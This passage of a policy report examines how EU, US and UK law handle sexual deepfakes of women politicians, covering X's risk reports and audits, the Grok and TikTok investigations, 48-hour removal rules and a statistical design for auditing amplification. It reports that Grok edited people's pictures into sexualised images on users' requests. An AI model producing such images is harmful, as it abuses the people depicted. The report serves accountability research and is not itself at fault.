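Article 40 deals with access to data, for regulators and for researchers.

### X's reports on its own risks

X's third risk report, which X (2025) published as a summary, covers the year to 30 June 2025 and lists gender-based violence and recommender systems among its subjects. But Vergnolle examined all three of X's annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk, although Grok was answering questions and making pictures for X's users throughout the third year. After studying the legal and technical links between Grok and X, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

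Grok began editing other people's pictures on request in December 2025, six months after the third report's period ended, so the omission doesn't show that X ignored the feature behind the January scandal. Article 34 separately requires a company to assess its risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The Commission is now investigating whether X did so for Grok, among other questions.

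Vergnolle also looked at how X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material. One report calls it a "highly adversarial area" but concludes that X's controls manage the risk, and classes it as low. A company could reach such a rating by scoring severity and probability from 1 to 5, multiplying them, and then reducing the result to account for its safeguards. Sexual deepfakes of politicians might score 5 × 4 = 20 out of 25, which is high. If the company judges that its safeguards remove 80% of the risk, the score falls to 4, which is low. If the safeguards actually remove only half, the score should be 10. The rating depends mostly on the 80% estimate, which outsiders can't check without knowing how many people saw the fakes that got through.

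X also blacked out parts of the report it published. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, looked into the Commission's refusal to release X's risk report. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, her decision of 7 May 2026 criticised the Commission for presuming the whole document was confidential instead of examining it part by part. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to release documents.

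*From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, compared how the first two published rounds of risk reports dealt with elections and civic debate, and found no substantive change. A third round came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that lets an AI assistant search the reports and audits and cite the page it found. A journalist could use it to check in an afternoon which companies have written anything about deepfakes of politicians.

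### What the auditors concluded

DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on both Article 34 and Article 35, even though the Commission was investigating X on those points. The article describes this as a break with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which did most of the early audits, were trying to establish. X then replaced FTI with BDO for the second round, while every other platform kept its auditor.

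BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) covers X up to 30 June 2025, so neither audit could have examined the pictures that Grok generated that winter. The first audit that could examine them is the one for the year to June 2026.

Auditors give an opinion on each duty as a whole, and Article 34 puts gender-based violence in the same duty as elections, public health and illegal content. FTI's negative opinions on X are therefore serious criticism of how the company managed risk, but they don't show how well it dealt with abuse of women in particular. A positive opinion would be just as hard to interpret, because an auditor can confirm that a company listed the risk, consulted its experts and recorded a decision without learning how many people saw a fake of a minister. No audit published under Article 37 by early December 2026 appears to report how many views abuse of women politicians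 got from a ranked feed.

KPMG compared the audits for 2024/25 and found that duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions, especially those on handling complaints, working with trusted flaggers (organisations whose reports a platform must treat as a priority) and dealing with repeated misuse. Auditors seem to find most fault where the rules are specific, and they can test duties like these with a sample of files. The Commission's formal requests for information mostly concerned the vaguer duties in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and mitigate systemic risks, followed by the rules on recommender systems.

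*Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Compact, 2026), written by KPMG specialists, reports that TikTok's second audit left out the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech. The EU-wide legal definition of hate speech covers race, religion and national or ethnic origin but not sex, so this omission matters less for women politicians than it might appear. The Commission's own investigation provides better evidence about TikTok's recommendations.

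### The state of the cases

| Case | Opened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X: blue ticks, advertising records, researchers' access to data | December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025; action plan accepted in July 2026; court challenge pending |
| X: recommender systems | December 2023, extended in January 2026 | No decision |
| X: Grok | January 2026 | No decision |
| TikTok: researchers' access to data | February 2024 | Preliminary finding of breach, October 2025 |
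| TikTok: "rabbit holes" in the For You feed | February 2024 | Preliminary finding of breach, November 2026 |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary finding of breach, December 2026 |

A preliminary finding is a formal accusation. The company can see the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's annual worldwide turnover.

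### Grok and X's recommender system

The Grok case is the most relevant to synthetic harassment. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a new investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The announcement mentions manipulated sexually explicit images and negative effects related to gender-based violence. The Commission is also investigating whether X sent it a risk assessment for Grok's features before launching them.

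On the same day, the Commission extended its older investigation of X's recommender systems to include the switch to ranking by Grok. Together, the two cases cover both the making of the images and their spread. But they are separate, and the Commission could decide the Grok case on X's missing paperwork and weak safeguards alone. That would be the quicker way to prove a breach, but it would leave the question of amplification open, because the Commission would not need to establish how many people saw the images or how many of those views came from the For You feed.

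Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, treats the Grok investigation as undecided. She calls it a stress test for the law because it includes images of children, the kind of material that is most clearly illegal. If the Commission can't act effectively on those images, she argues, it will struggle with more contested harms such as disinformation. Bikini pictures of a deputy prime minister are closer to these contested harms than to the images of children.

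The EU has also banned AI systems designed to undress people in pictures. The ban took effect in the week Vergnolle was writing, and she doubts whether adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones. Even a well-enforced ban would limit only the supply of new images. Existing images, and those made with tools outside the EU's reach, can still appear in feeds and search results, and the DSA is the law that deals with that.

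### The fine, the action plan and the appeal

The Commission's €120 million fine against X was the first under the DSA. According to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), the Commission imposed it because X's blue ticks misled users, its advertising records were not transparent enough and it failed to give researchers access to public data. None of these violations concerned ranking or abuse.

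The third breach matters most here. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to put things right, and X has six months to carry it out, which runs to mid-January 2027. Under the plan, as the European Commission describes it, X will:

- give eligible researchers access to public data free of charge
- screen their applications faster
- stop using its terms of service to forbid them from scraping public data, which means collecting it automatically from the site
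- pay for an external audit of these changes and carry out all of its recommendations

The change to the terms of service could matter more than the free data. AlgorithmWatch closed its Instagram project in 2021 after Facebook objected that automated collection broke its terms. From 2027, an eligible group that collects Grok's replies from X's public pages should face no such objection from X.

X's court challenge, filed in February 2026, continues despite the plan. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support the challenge at the EU's General Court. If X won, the Commission would lose its only completed decision on researchers' access to data, and other platforms would have less reason to improve the access they give.

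### TikTok's rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to assess and reduce the risk that its For You feed draws people into long runs of similar videos. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

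*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that EU officials spent two and a half years building their testing tools. They obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said they didn't need the exact algorithm. The officials keep the details of their tests secret so that platforms can't game them. This is reasonable for an investigator, but it means that outside researchers can't yet check or repeat the work.

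The Commission also found that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "Not Interested" stopped working after a while. When Kaplan and colleagues tested that button on copied accounts, it reduced videos on the topic to about the level an untrained account would see. Both findings can be true if the button's effect wears off only after the few hundred videos that an outside experiment can follow.

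In the TikTok case, investigators chose videos that were legal and within the platform's rules to show that repetition was harmful even if no single video was. By contrast, a single fake of a politician can damage her if 500,000 people each see it once, even if every viewer's feed is varied. An audit modelled on the TikTok case would look for long runs of similar videos in one person's feed and could miss a fake that reached a very wide audience.

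The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch. This might not help women in politics. When Milli and colleagues reordered Twitter feeds by users' stated preferences, attacks on the reader's political opponents stayed about as common as before.

The case is still an important precedent. Officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based ranking. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that it has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission has now taken the position that a company breaches Article 34 if its report names a risk but does not analyse how its recommender system contributes to it. The same argument would apply equally to gender-based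 violence.

DSA enforcement has so far prioritised children. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, concentrates on children's safety and addictive design. Officials presented the TikTok case as preparation for a proposed law on recommendations to children. Of the cases in the table, only the Grok investigation is known to mention gender-based violence.

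### How researchers get data

The DSA provides for three levels of access:

| Who asks | What they can get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission | Internal documents, databases and explanations of algorithms | It collects what it needs to prove a breach, and most of it stays confidential |
| Vetted researchers | Non-public data for one approved project | The company can object; the project must study risks in the EU |
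| Other eligible researchers, including non-profits | Public posts and their public counts | No record of where each view took place |

Most researchers have so far had to rely on the third level, which platforms usually provide through a research interface. TikTok's interface returns a video's total views, likes, comments and shares. It does not divide the views between the For You feed, search and the poster's own page, so auditors can't use it to calculate an amplification ratio. It also excludes videos that TikTok has removed. An auditor who searches a week after an incident will find the fakes that TikTok missed but not the ones it removed, even if those reached a larger audience before removal.

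TikTok's interface also omits some public videos. When the group AI Forensics looked up videos from donated viewing histories in 2025, the interface returned nothing for about one in eight, with no apparent reason. An auditor could adjust the totals if the missing videos were a random selection, but nobody outside TikTok knows whether they are.

Under the daily limit, the Danish researchers who collected viewing histories would have needed 265 days to get details of every TikTok video in them through the interface. In October 2025 the Commission adopted preliminary findings against TikTok on data access for researchers (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). Researchers have struggled to get any access to X, which blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into AI-generated sexual images.

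The second level of access is more promising. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for non-public data through the regulator of the country where the platform has its European base. For X and TikTok, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they will keep the data secure. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides whether to accept the company's request.

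The Commission's rules give examples of data that researchers may request, including records of the content that individual people were exposed to, data on recommendations, and the results of companies' internal experiments. With the first two, a researcher could count the views that a known set of fakes got in each part of the platform. The third would give researchers access to results from holdout groups like the one Twitter ran.

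Martin describes an internal TikTok review, revealed by Bloomberg, of changes meant to stop the feed from repeating harmful subjects. TikTok withheld the changes from a control group of about 10% of its users, ten times the proportion in Twitter's holdout group and on a much larger platform. Comparing the AI-generated fakes seen by the two groups would show whether the safety changes reduce exposure to abuse as well as to sad videos. It would not show how much ranking amplifies abuse, since both groups had a ranked feed.

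### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness of the yearly audits is that the platform chooses and pays the auditor. X changed auditors after a critical report, as a sceptic would predict, but this is a single case, and a company may change auditors for reasons of cost or convenience.

Article 37 has some safeguards for auditors' independence. The fee can't depend on the result, the auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous year, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, and FTI's report shows that a paid auditor can reach a harsh verdict. But a firm that wants to be hired again next year knows what happened to FTI, and the ten-year limit does little to reduce that pressure. The better protection is that the Commission doesn't have to accept the auditor's opinion.

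The deeper problem is that the benchmarks are vague. Suppose an auditor finds that fakes of women politicians get 60 views per million in a platform's ranked feed and 20 in its unprofiled feed. The DSA doesn't specify whether that is a breach. The company can call 60 in a million negligible, a campaigner can call a threefold increase a scandal, and the auditor has no standard for choosing between them. Auditors therefore have good reason to stay with questions about procedure, which they can answer.

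The argument for the DSA's vague wording is that a precise law would have been out of date almost at once. Nobody drafting it in 2020 could have written a rule about a chatbot that replies to posts with fake undressed images of people, yet Article 34 covers it. The Commission can also clarify the standard case by case. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for not properly assessing the severity and likelihood of the risk from scam advertisements, or sufficiently examining tactics that scammers used repeatedly. Companies now have some idea of what an inadequate report looks like, but they still don't know what level of exposure is acceptable.

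This approach is slow, however. The investigation of X's recommender systems is three years old, and the TikTok finding took more than two and a half years. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), from the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counts five preliminary findings against TikTok and few serious consequences, and argues that the Commission could already intervene. The DSA allows temporary orders in urgent cases where users risk serious damage. Such an order would suit a fake that appears three weeks before an election much better than a standard investigation, which would finish long after the vote.

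The third objection is that pressure from the United States may deter the EU from using its powers. Donald Trump described the EU's fine on X as censorship. A few weeks later, the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. The Justice Department accuses the Commission of trying to regulate American companies that are not present or operating in its jurisdiction. X's *Independent Audit* (2024) gives a Dublin address for the company that provides the service, which seems at odds with that accusation, although the complaint may be about the company's American owners.

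The Commission replied that legislating to protect its citizens is a sovereign right, and that it applies the law objectively. Since the fine, it has opened the Grok case and issued preliminary findings against both TikTok and Meta, which gives its reply some support. Peers notes that nearly half of the companies on the Commission's list are not American. Even so, the two undecided X cases are the most likely to anger Washington, and nobody outside the Commission can tell whether they are slow because they are difficult or sensitive.

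An audit of distribution is least open to the charge of censorship, because counting how often a feed showed a fake does not remove the post or punish the person who posted it. Officials made a similar point about the TikTok case, stressing that it concerned the design of the feed and not the removal of content.

### Could the EU order such an audit today?

The Commission can already require X, TikTok, Meta or Google to hand over view records for a list of known fakes and to explain how their systems ranked them. Its case against Meta suggests that it knows how to use such figures. The Commission found that millions of scam advertisements had produced billions of impressions in the EU, and some of the tactics it described used AI-generated images of public figures. Views of advertisements are easier to count because the DSA obliges platforms to publish how many people each one reached, while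 the Commission would have to request the figures for ordinary posts.

The European Commission couldn't simply instruct a platform's yearly auditor to calculate an amplification ratio for fakes of women politicians. The auditor must check whether the company complied with Article 34, and a company can argue that it complied even if it never calculated that ratio. The Commission would have more control after finding a breach of the rules on systemic risk. The company must then submit an action plan that includes an independent audit and explains the audit's method, and the Commission decides whether the plan is adequate. If the Grok investigation finds such a breach, the Commission could insist that the audit measure views by feed, search and thread. X's existing plan leads only to an audit of its advertising records and of researchers' access to data.

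Vetted researchers can request platform data without waiting for a finding of breach. A university team could apply to Coimisiún na Meán today for the view counts of every known fake of a serving MEP on TikTok or X, along with the same figures for the unprofiled feed. This is probably the quickest route to this data for anyone outside the Commission. The politician herself can report the image and complain to her national regulator, but she can't demand to know how many people the platform showed it to.

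All these powers concern risks in the EU, so they would be of little help to Adanech Abiebie in Addis Ababa, even though the same TikTok feed serves both places. They also don't cover private messages, so no one could have used them to trace the image of Gráinne Seoige through WhatsApp.

In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all documents relating to Grok until the end of the year. Unless the Commission extends the order, X could start deleting evidence from the Grok scandal in January 2027.

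## Removal laws in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain both give platforms 48 hours to take down non-consensual intimate imagery after a victim reports it. These deadlines apply to particular images, unlike the EU's audit duties, which cover the risks of a whole service. A platform can meet the deadlines without knowing how many people saw an image.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

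Donald Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-made fakes, which it calls "digital forgeries" (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). It also requires "covered platforms" to set up a removal process, which they had a year to do. The criminal provisions took effect immediately.

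A covered platform is a website, online service or app that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", according to the definition quoted by the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025). This clearly includes X, TikTok and Instagram, but a search engine doesn't fit it well.

Removal works like this:

1. The person in the image, or someone she authorises, sends the platform a signed request. It must identify the image, state in good faith that she didn't consent to its publication and give contact details.
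2. The platform removes the image as soon as it can, and no later than 48 hours after a valid request.
3. It also makes reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.
4. If the platform fails, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can take it to court.

A voter or journalist who comes across a fake of a senator can report it under the platform's own rules, but the 48-hour removal period begins only when the senator or her representative sends a request.

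The Act covers only nudity and explicit sexual conduct, so most of Grok's bikini pictures fall outside it, as would a fake of a politician kissing a colleague.

Platforms' duties under the Take It Down Act began on 19 May 2026. The FTC immediately sent warning letters to several unnamed platforms, according to National Law Review; Newsroom America reports that a dozen websites received them. *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (FTC, 2026) tells platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance and announces a site where people can complain. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026), published in September, gives instructions for victims whose requests have gone unanswered for 48 hours. These are early steps, and a warning letter carries no penalty.

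### Britain's matching rule

Section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added a 48-hour rule to the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's main law on platforms. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The duty | Remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request | Run proportionate systems designed to remove it within 48 hours of a report |
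| Who can report | The person shown or her representative | The same |
| Copies | Known identical copies | Content the platform identifies as the same or substantially the same |
| Search engines | Probably not covered | Covered |
| In force | 19 May 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

The British duty concerns a company's systems, so one late removal isn't automatically a breach. It also covers search engines, which might help with the leftover search records that Agora found for European parliamentarians. However, a line of text pointing to a deleted page may not count as an intimate image.

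The rule is in force, but Ofcom hasn't finished the code of practice that tells companies how to comply. *Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images* (Ferguson, 2026) reported on 25 November that the regulator was consulting on the code. Ministers can also set up a register of images that companies must block and appoint "trusted flaggers" to report images, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Anyone who disobeys a final Ofcom order about intimate images can face prosecution.

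Ofcom also wants platforms to block known images before anyone sees them. It told them to have hash matching in place by 30 September 2026 or prove that another method works equally well, and it has begun monitoring their efforts (Ofcom, 2026). A hash is a digital fingerprint of an image. A woman can create one on her own device and share it without sending the picture, and platforms can then block uploads that match. This helps with images that people keep re-posting, but it would have done little about the Grok images in January, because almost all of them were new and had no hash on file.

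### What the 48 hours leave out

Suppose a platform removes two fakes, each 40 hours after a report. Both removals meet the deadline, though ten people saw one fake and a million saw the other. The platform misses the deadline on a third fake, which 200 people saw, by removing it after 60 hours. Its record is two successes and one failure, and the failure accounts for 0.02% of the views.

The clock also starts with the report, which may come long after the image went up. If views follow the pattern that Code for Africa found for engagement, with 80% coming in the first 48 hours, and tail off steadily, the share that has already happened t hours after posting is:

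share = 1 − 0.2^(t/48)

Suppose a fake of a minister would eventually get a million views if nobody removed it, and she reports it 20 hours after it appears.

| Platform removes it | Views before removal | Meets the deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 490,000 | Yes |
| 10 hours after her report | 630,000 | Yes |
| 40 hours after her report | 870,000 | Yes |
| 60 hours after her report | 930,000 | No |

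Nearly half the views come before she has told anyone about the fake. The lawful delay of 40 hours adds 380,000 views, while the breach in the last row adds about 60,000 compared with the lawful removal in the row above. A feed that showed the fake to fewer people on its first day could prevent more views than perfect compliance with the law.

Regulators' other deals with platforms have the same gap. X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of illegal terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and 85% of them within 48 hours, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). The remaining 15% could include the posts with the largest audiences. X's first quarterly report showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still has concerns about how effectively X removes illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and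 Grok investigation*.

### A reporting test on X in 2024

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested X's reporting system before either law existed. They made 50 nude images of people who don't exist, posted them on X, and reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed within 25 hours all the images reported for copyright, but removed none of the others in more than three weeks.

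The likely reason is that a platform that ignores a valid complaint under US copyright law risks being liable for the infringement, while no federal law then put similar pressure on a platform that ignored a report of a sexual fake. The gap of 25 to nothing is far too large to be due to chance, but the test was small and covered a single platform. X also had no real victim to identify, which may have counted against the nudity reports.

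Copyright was a poor remedy. A woman usually holds no rights in a fake a stranger made unless he built it from a photograph she took herself, and even a successful copyright complaint can reveal her name to him.

Both countries now set a legal deadline for removing reported intimate imagery. Repeating the 2024 test would be an easy way to check whether X meets it. The repeat should also record each image's views at the time of removal. On the curve above, an image would have had 57% of its views 25 hours after it appeared, even if its victim reported it immediately.

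### The case for removing first

Removing an image stops all further views of it on that platform, whether they would have come from ranking, search or a friend's link, and the woman shown doesn't have to prove that the feed amplified it. Calculating an amplification ratio takes months and requires data that companies rarely share, so it doesn't help a woman whose image is online now.

The harm is also so common that action can't wait for research. SWGfL, the charity that runs Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, estimates that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year. In the British parliamentary debate of 2 March 2026, the sponsor of the 48-hour amendment described television presenter Christina Trevanion's ordeal in trying to get sexual deepfakes of herself removed. "It's too late for me," Trevanion had told her, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime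 and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

Removal laws require a report to identify the image, so Gráinne Seoige couldn't have used one against copies in WhatsApp groups she had never seen. Offshore sites may also ignore these laws. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety calls it particularly challenging to recover payments from overseas sites with no UK assets (Griffiths, 2026).

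Fast removal can also catch lawful posts. PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §223a* explains that a US platform isn't liable for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. When in doubt, the safe choice is therefore to delete. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. Britain's version lets a platform refuse removal if it concludes that the content isn't an intimate image or that the person reporting it isn't the subject. But it gives a fast complaints procedure only to the person who made the report, not to the person whose post is removed.

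### What Ofcom could make platforms measure

Ofcom already has stronger tools for measuring reach than the 48-hour rule suggests. Under the Online Safety Act, it can demand any information it needs for its online safety work, including information a company would have to generate. X therefore couldn't refuse such a demand on the grounds that it had never counted the views of Grok's images by feed, thread and search. Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of a pornography site £30,000 for failing to respond to a demand for information. The threat of larger penalties would matter more to a company the size of X or Meta.

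Ofcom can also commission a report from an outside expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person", at the company's expense. It can choose the expert itself or insist on approving the company's choice, whereas in the EU's yearly audits the platform picks the auditor. Ofcom can also require the largest services to publish transparency reports, which can cover how many users are assumed to have encountered illegal content. That figure is close to what an audit of distribution needs, but it excludes legal abuse and has no comparison feed. So far, these powers do not appear to have produced a count of views of fakes of women politicians.

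Ofcom contacted X about Grok on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) records that on 14 October, after X had changed its age checks, Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about protecting children to concentrate on illegal content. The case is still open, and X could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

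One of X's duties in the case is to minimise the time for which the worst illegal content is present, which Ofcom can judge by measuring how long the content stays up. Another is to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering that content, and the natural evidence for this is the number of people who did encounter it. Ofcom says it has gathered an extensive amount of information but hasn't disclosed whether that includes view counts.

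Ofcom has moved more cautiously on recommendation systems. In June 2025 it proposed to stop illegal content "going viral", partly through changes to recommender systems. The feed measure it adopted in November 2026 concerns illegal content in children's feeds (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2026). Adults who see a fake of their MP in a ranked feed will have to rely on the general duties.

In its November 2025 guidance on women and girls, Ofcom says it expects companies to reduce the reach and spread of misogynistic abuse and to prevent coordinated pile-ons, even when the posts are legal. The guidance isn't binding, but Ofcom will report on the industry's progress in summer 2027 and may then recommend changes to the law. Before writing that report, it could ask companies for prevalence figures to test their claims about reach, since answers about their policies alone will probably be reassuring.

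Independent researchers may eventually get access too, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make rules that would require platforms to supply data for research into online safety. The value of that access would depend on the details of the rules. If they covered only public posts and their total views, British researchers would have about the same access as most of their EU colleagues have now.

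None of these measures works quickly. Ofcom must go to court to restrict a service, and Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim action itself. With that power, Ofcom could tell a platform to stop recommending a fake in the last week of a campaign and to preserve its view records.

### American bills and the First Amendment

The FTC can already order companies to answer detailed questions, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In December 2020 it used this power to ask nine social media and video companies about their data practices and algorithms. Its report, published nearly four years later, covered privacy, not abuse. The agency could ask how many views images received before platforms removed them under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but nothing requires it to.

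Members of Congress have proposed broader laws. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2021 and again in 2023, would have made platforms supply data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. The Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022 resembled the EU's law more closely, with risk assessments, independent audits and a new office in the FTC. Neither bill passed.

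Opponents of disclosure laws argue that they compel speech, which the First Amendment restricts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech, harassment and disinformation. The judges thought the law probably forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A related worry is that once a company must publish figures on a kind of speech, officials can press it to lower them.

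Laws that require platforms to disclose view counts may be easier to defend in court than laws that must define prohibited content. Florida passed a law in 2021 that required platforms to tell users on request how many people had been shown their posts. An appeals court blocked much of the law in 2022 but let that requirement stand. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out that ruling because the lower courts had not analysed the full scope of the laws before them, so it is no longer a precedent. The Court also treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as protected expression, which would make a law against amplification much harder to defend than one requiring platforms to disclose view counts.

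Congress could narrow the dispute by requiring the count only for images that platforms remove. A platform that accepts a valid removal request has already decided that the image qualifies, so it would not need to define harassment or give an opinion about it. It would only have to record how many times it had shown the image, and in which part of the service, and tell the woman pictured. Companies could still object to the cost and to having to publish evidence against themselves. The count would cover only reported intimate images, so it would leave out the bikini pictures and every fake that its subject never found.

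## A design for an audit that measures distribution

Removal deadlines limit how long an image stays up after a report. An audit of distribution would measure how many times people saw the image and how many of those views the ranking added. The testable risk scenarios that Meßmer and Degeling recommended in 2023 are a good starting point. Their process consists of planning, defining scenarios, measuring, and evaluating the results. It leaves the statistics to the auditor, and these are the hard part because fakes of politicians are so rare.

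### Writing the scenario

Written out in full, the scenario for synthetic harassment of candidates could read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Affected party | Women standing for a national parliament |
| Characteristics | They have a public profile and are in the last four weeks of a campaign |
| Harm | Strangers see fabricated sexual or degrading images of them |
| Platform involvement | Ranked feeds, search and replies give those images a larger share of views than a comparison feed would |
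| Macro impact | Women leave politics, and voters judge candidates on fabricated evidence |

Auditors can use platform data to test the fourth part and to count the views in the third. The fifth requires interviews, including some with women who have left politics, because view counts don't show why someone decided not to stand again.

Meßmer and Degeling want people from the affected group involved in every audit, whoever runs it. In this audit, a former candidate might explain, for instance, that the worst material appeared in the replies under her own posts, which an auditor studying feeds could easily skip.

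They also advise against scoring a risk by multiplying severity and probability, and call putting numbers on such harms borderline cynical. They rank scenarios only as "high" or "normal" priority, based on how many people are affected, whether the harm is reversible and how hard it is to remedy. A sexual deepfake in the last weeks of a campaign is clearly high priority, because a correction after polling day would come too late to affect the vote.

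Before collecting any data, the auditor should write down what result would count against the scenario, because otherwise almost any result can look like confirmation. One possibility is a ratio whose whole margin of error lies below 1.2.

### Women and comparable men

An audit can show whether ranking amplifies abuse of women without studying any men, but it needs a matched group of men to show whether ranking amplifies abuse of women more than abuse of men. ISD's hashtag audit had no such group. For each woman, the auditor picks a man in the same country with a similar office, party position, number of followers and amount of news coverage. The follower and coverage figures should date from before the harassment campaign, because abuse can bring a woman followers and headlines, and matching on later figures would pair her with a more famous man.

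Suppose the audit finds these views of abuse per million:

| | Comparison feed | Ranked feed | Amplification ratio | Extra views per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 30 | 3 | 20 |
| Matched men | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

A company could truthfully say that its ranking treats women and men alike because it triples the views of abuse aimed at each group. But if abuse of women started with five times as many views, it would also gain five times as many. The audit should therefore publish both the amplification ratio and the number of extra views for each group.

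### Places and comparison feeds

Each part of a platform needs its own comparison:

| Where people see the abuse | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Home feed | Posts in time order, and the feed without personal data |
| Replies under a politician's post | The same replies in time order |
| Search results for her name | The same results sorted by date |
| Search suggestions | The most common searches that include her name |

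For the home feed, a holdout group would be better still, if the company has one. Without one, the auditor would be comparing people who choose a time-ordered feed with people who don't, which mixes the effect of ranking with differences in taste between the two groups.

The platform can avoid this problem by generating both the ranked and the chronological feed for the same people. It would pick 50,000 sessions at random, record the first 200 posts in each, and compute the first 200 posts the same person would have had in chronological order at that moment. This would give ten million posts from each feed. Milli and colleagues did something similar with volunteers' browsers. One weakness is that nobody saw the chronological posts, and some people might have stopped scrolling sooner if they had.

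### Sampling views

The companies already accept the idea of counting views. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explained that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in half an hour. Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company estimates prevalence by sampling content that people saw and labelling how much of it broke Facebook's own rules. But this measure leaves out content that the rules allow, and it includes no comparison feed.

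The definition of a view also affects the results. In Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a view counts when a post covers at least half the screen for a quarter of a second. Twitter's 2020 study set the minimum at half a second. A fake that someone scrolls past in 0.3 seconds therefore counts as viewed under Meta's rule but not under Twitter's. Either rule works if the auditor applies it to both feeds and to every platform.

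Suppose again that abuse takes 10 views per million in the comparison feed and 30 in the ranked feed. A sample of ten million views from each gives about 100 and 300 cases, a ratio of 3. The 95% interval, which allows for the luck of the sample, is:

interval = ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

Here a and b are the two numbers of cases. With 300 and 100, the square root is 0.115, and the interval runs from about 2.4 to 3.8. Other sample sizes give:

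| Views sampled from each feed | Cases, comparison feed | Cases, ranked feed | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 30 | 1.5 to 6.1 |
| 2.5 million | 25 | 75 | 1.9 to 4.7 |
| 10 million | 100 | 300 | 2.4 to 3.8 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.8 to 3.2 |

Ten million views from each feed is a reasonable target for estimating the ratio, but too few for comparing women with men. If men's figures were 2 and 4 per million, their ratio would be 2, and the women's ratio would be 1.5 times as high. With only 20 and 40 cases for the men, the interval around 1.5 would run from 0.8 to 2.7. The auditor would need about 21 million views from each feed to show that the difference was probably real.

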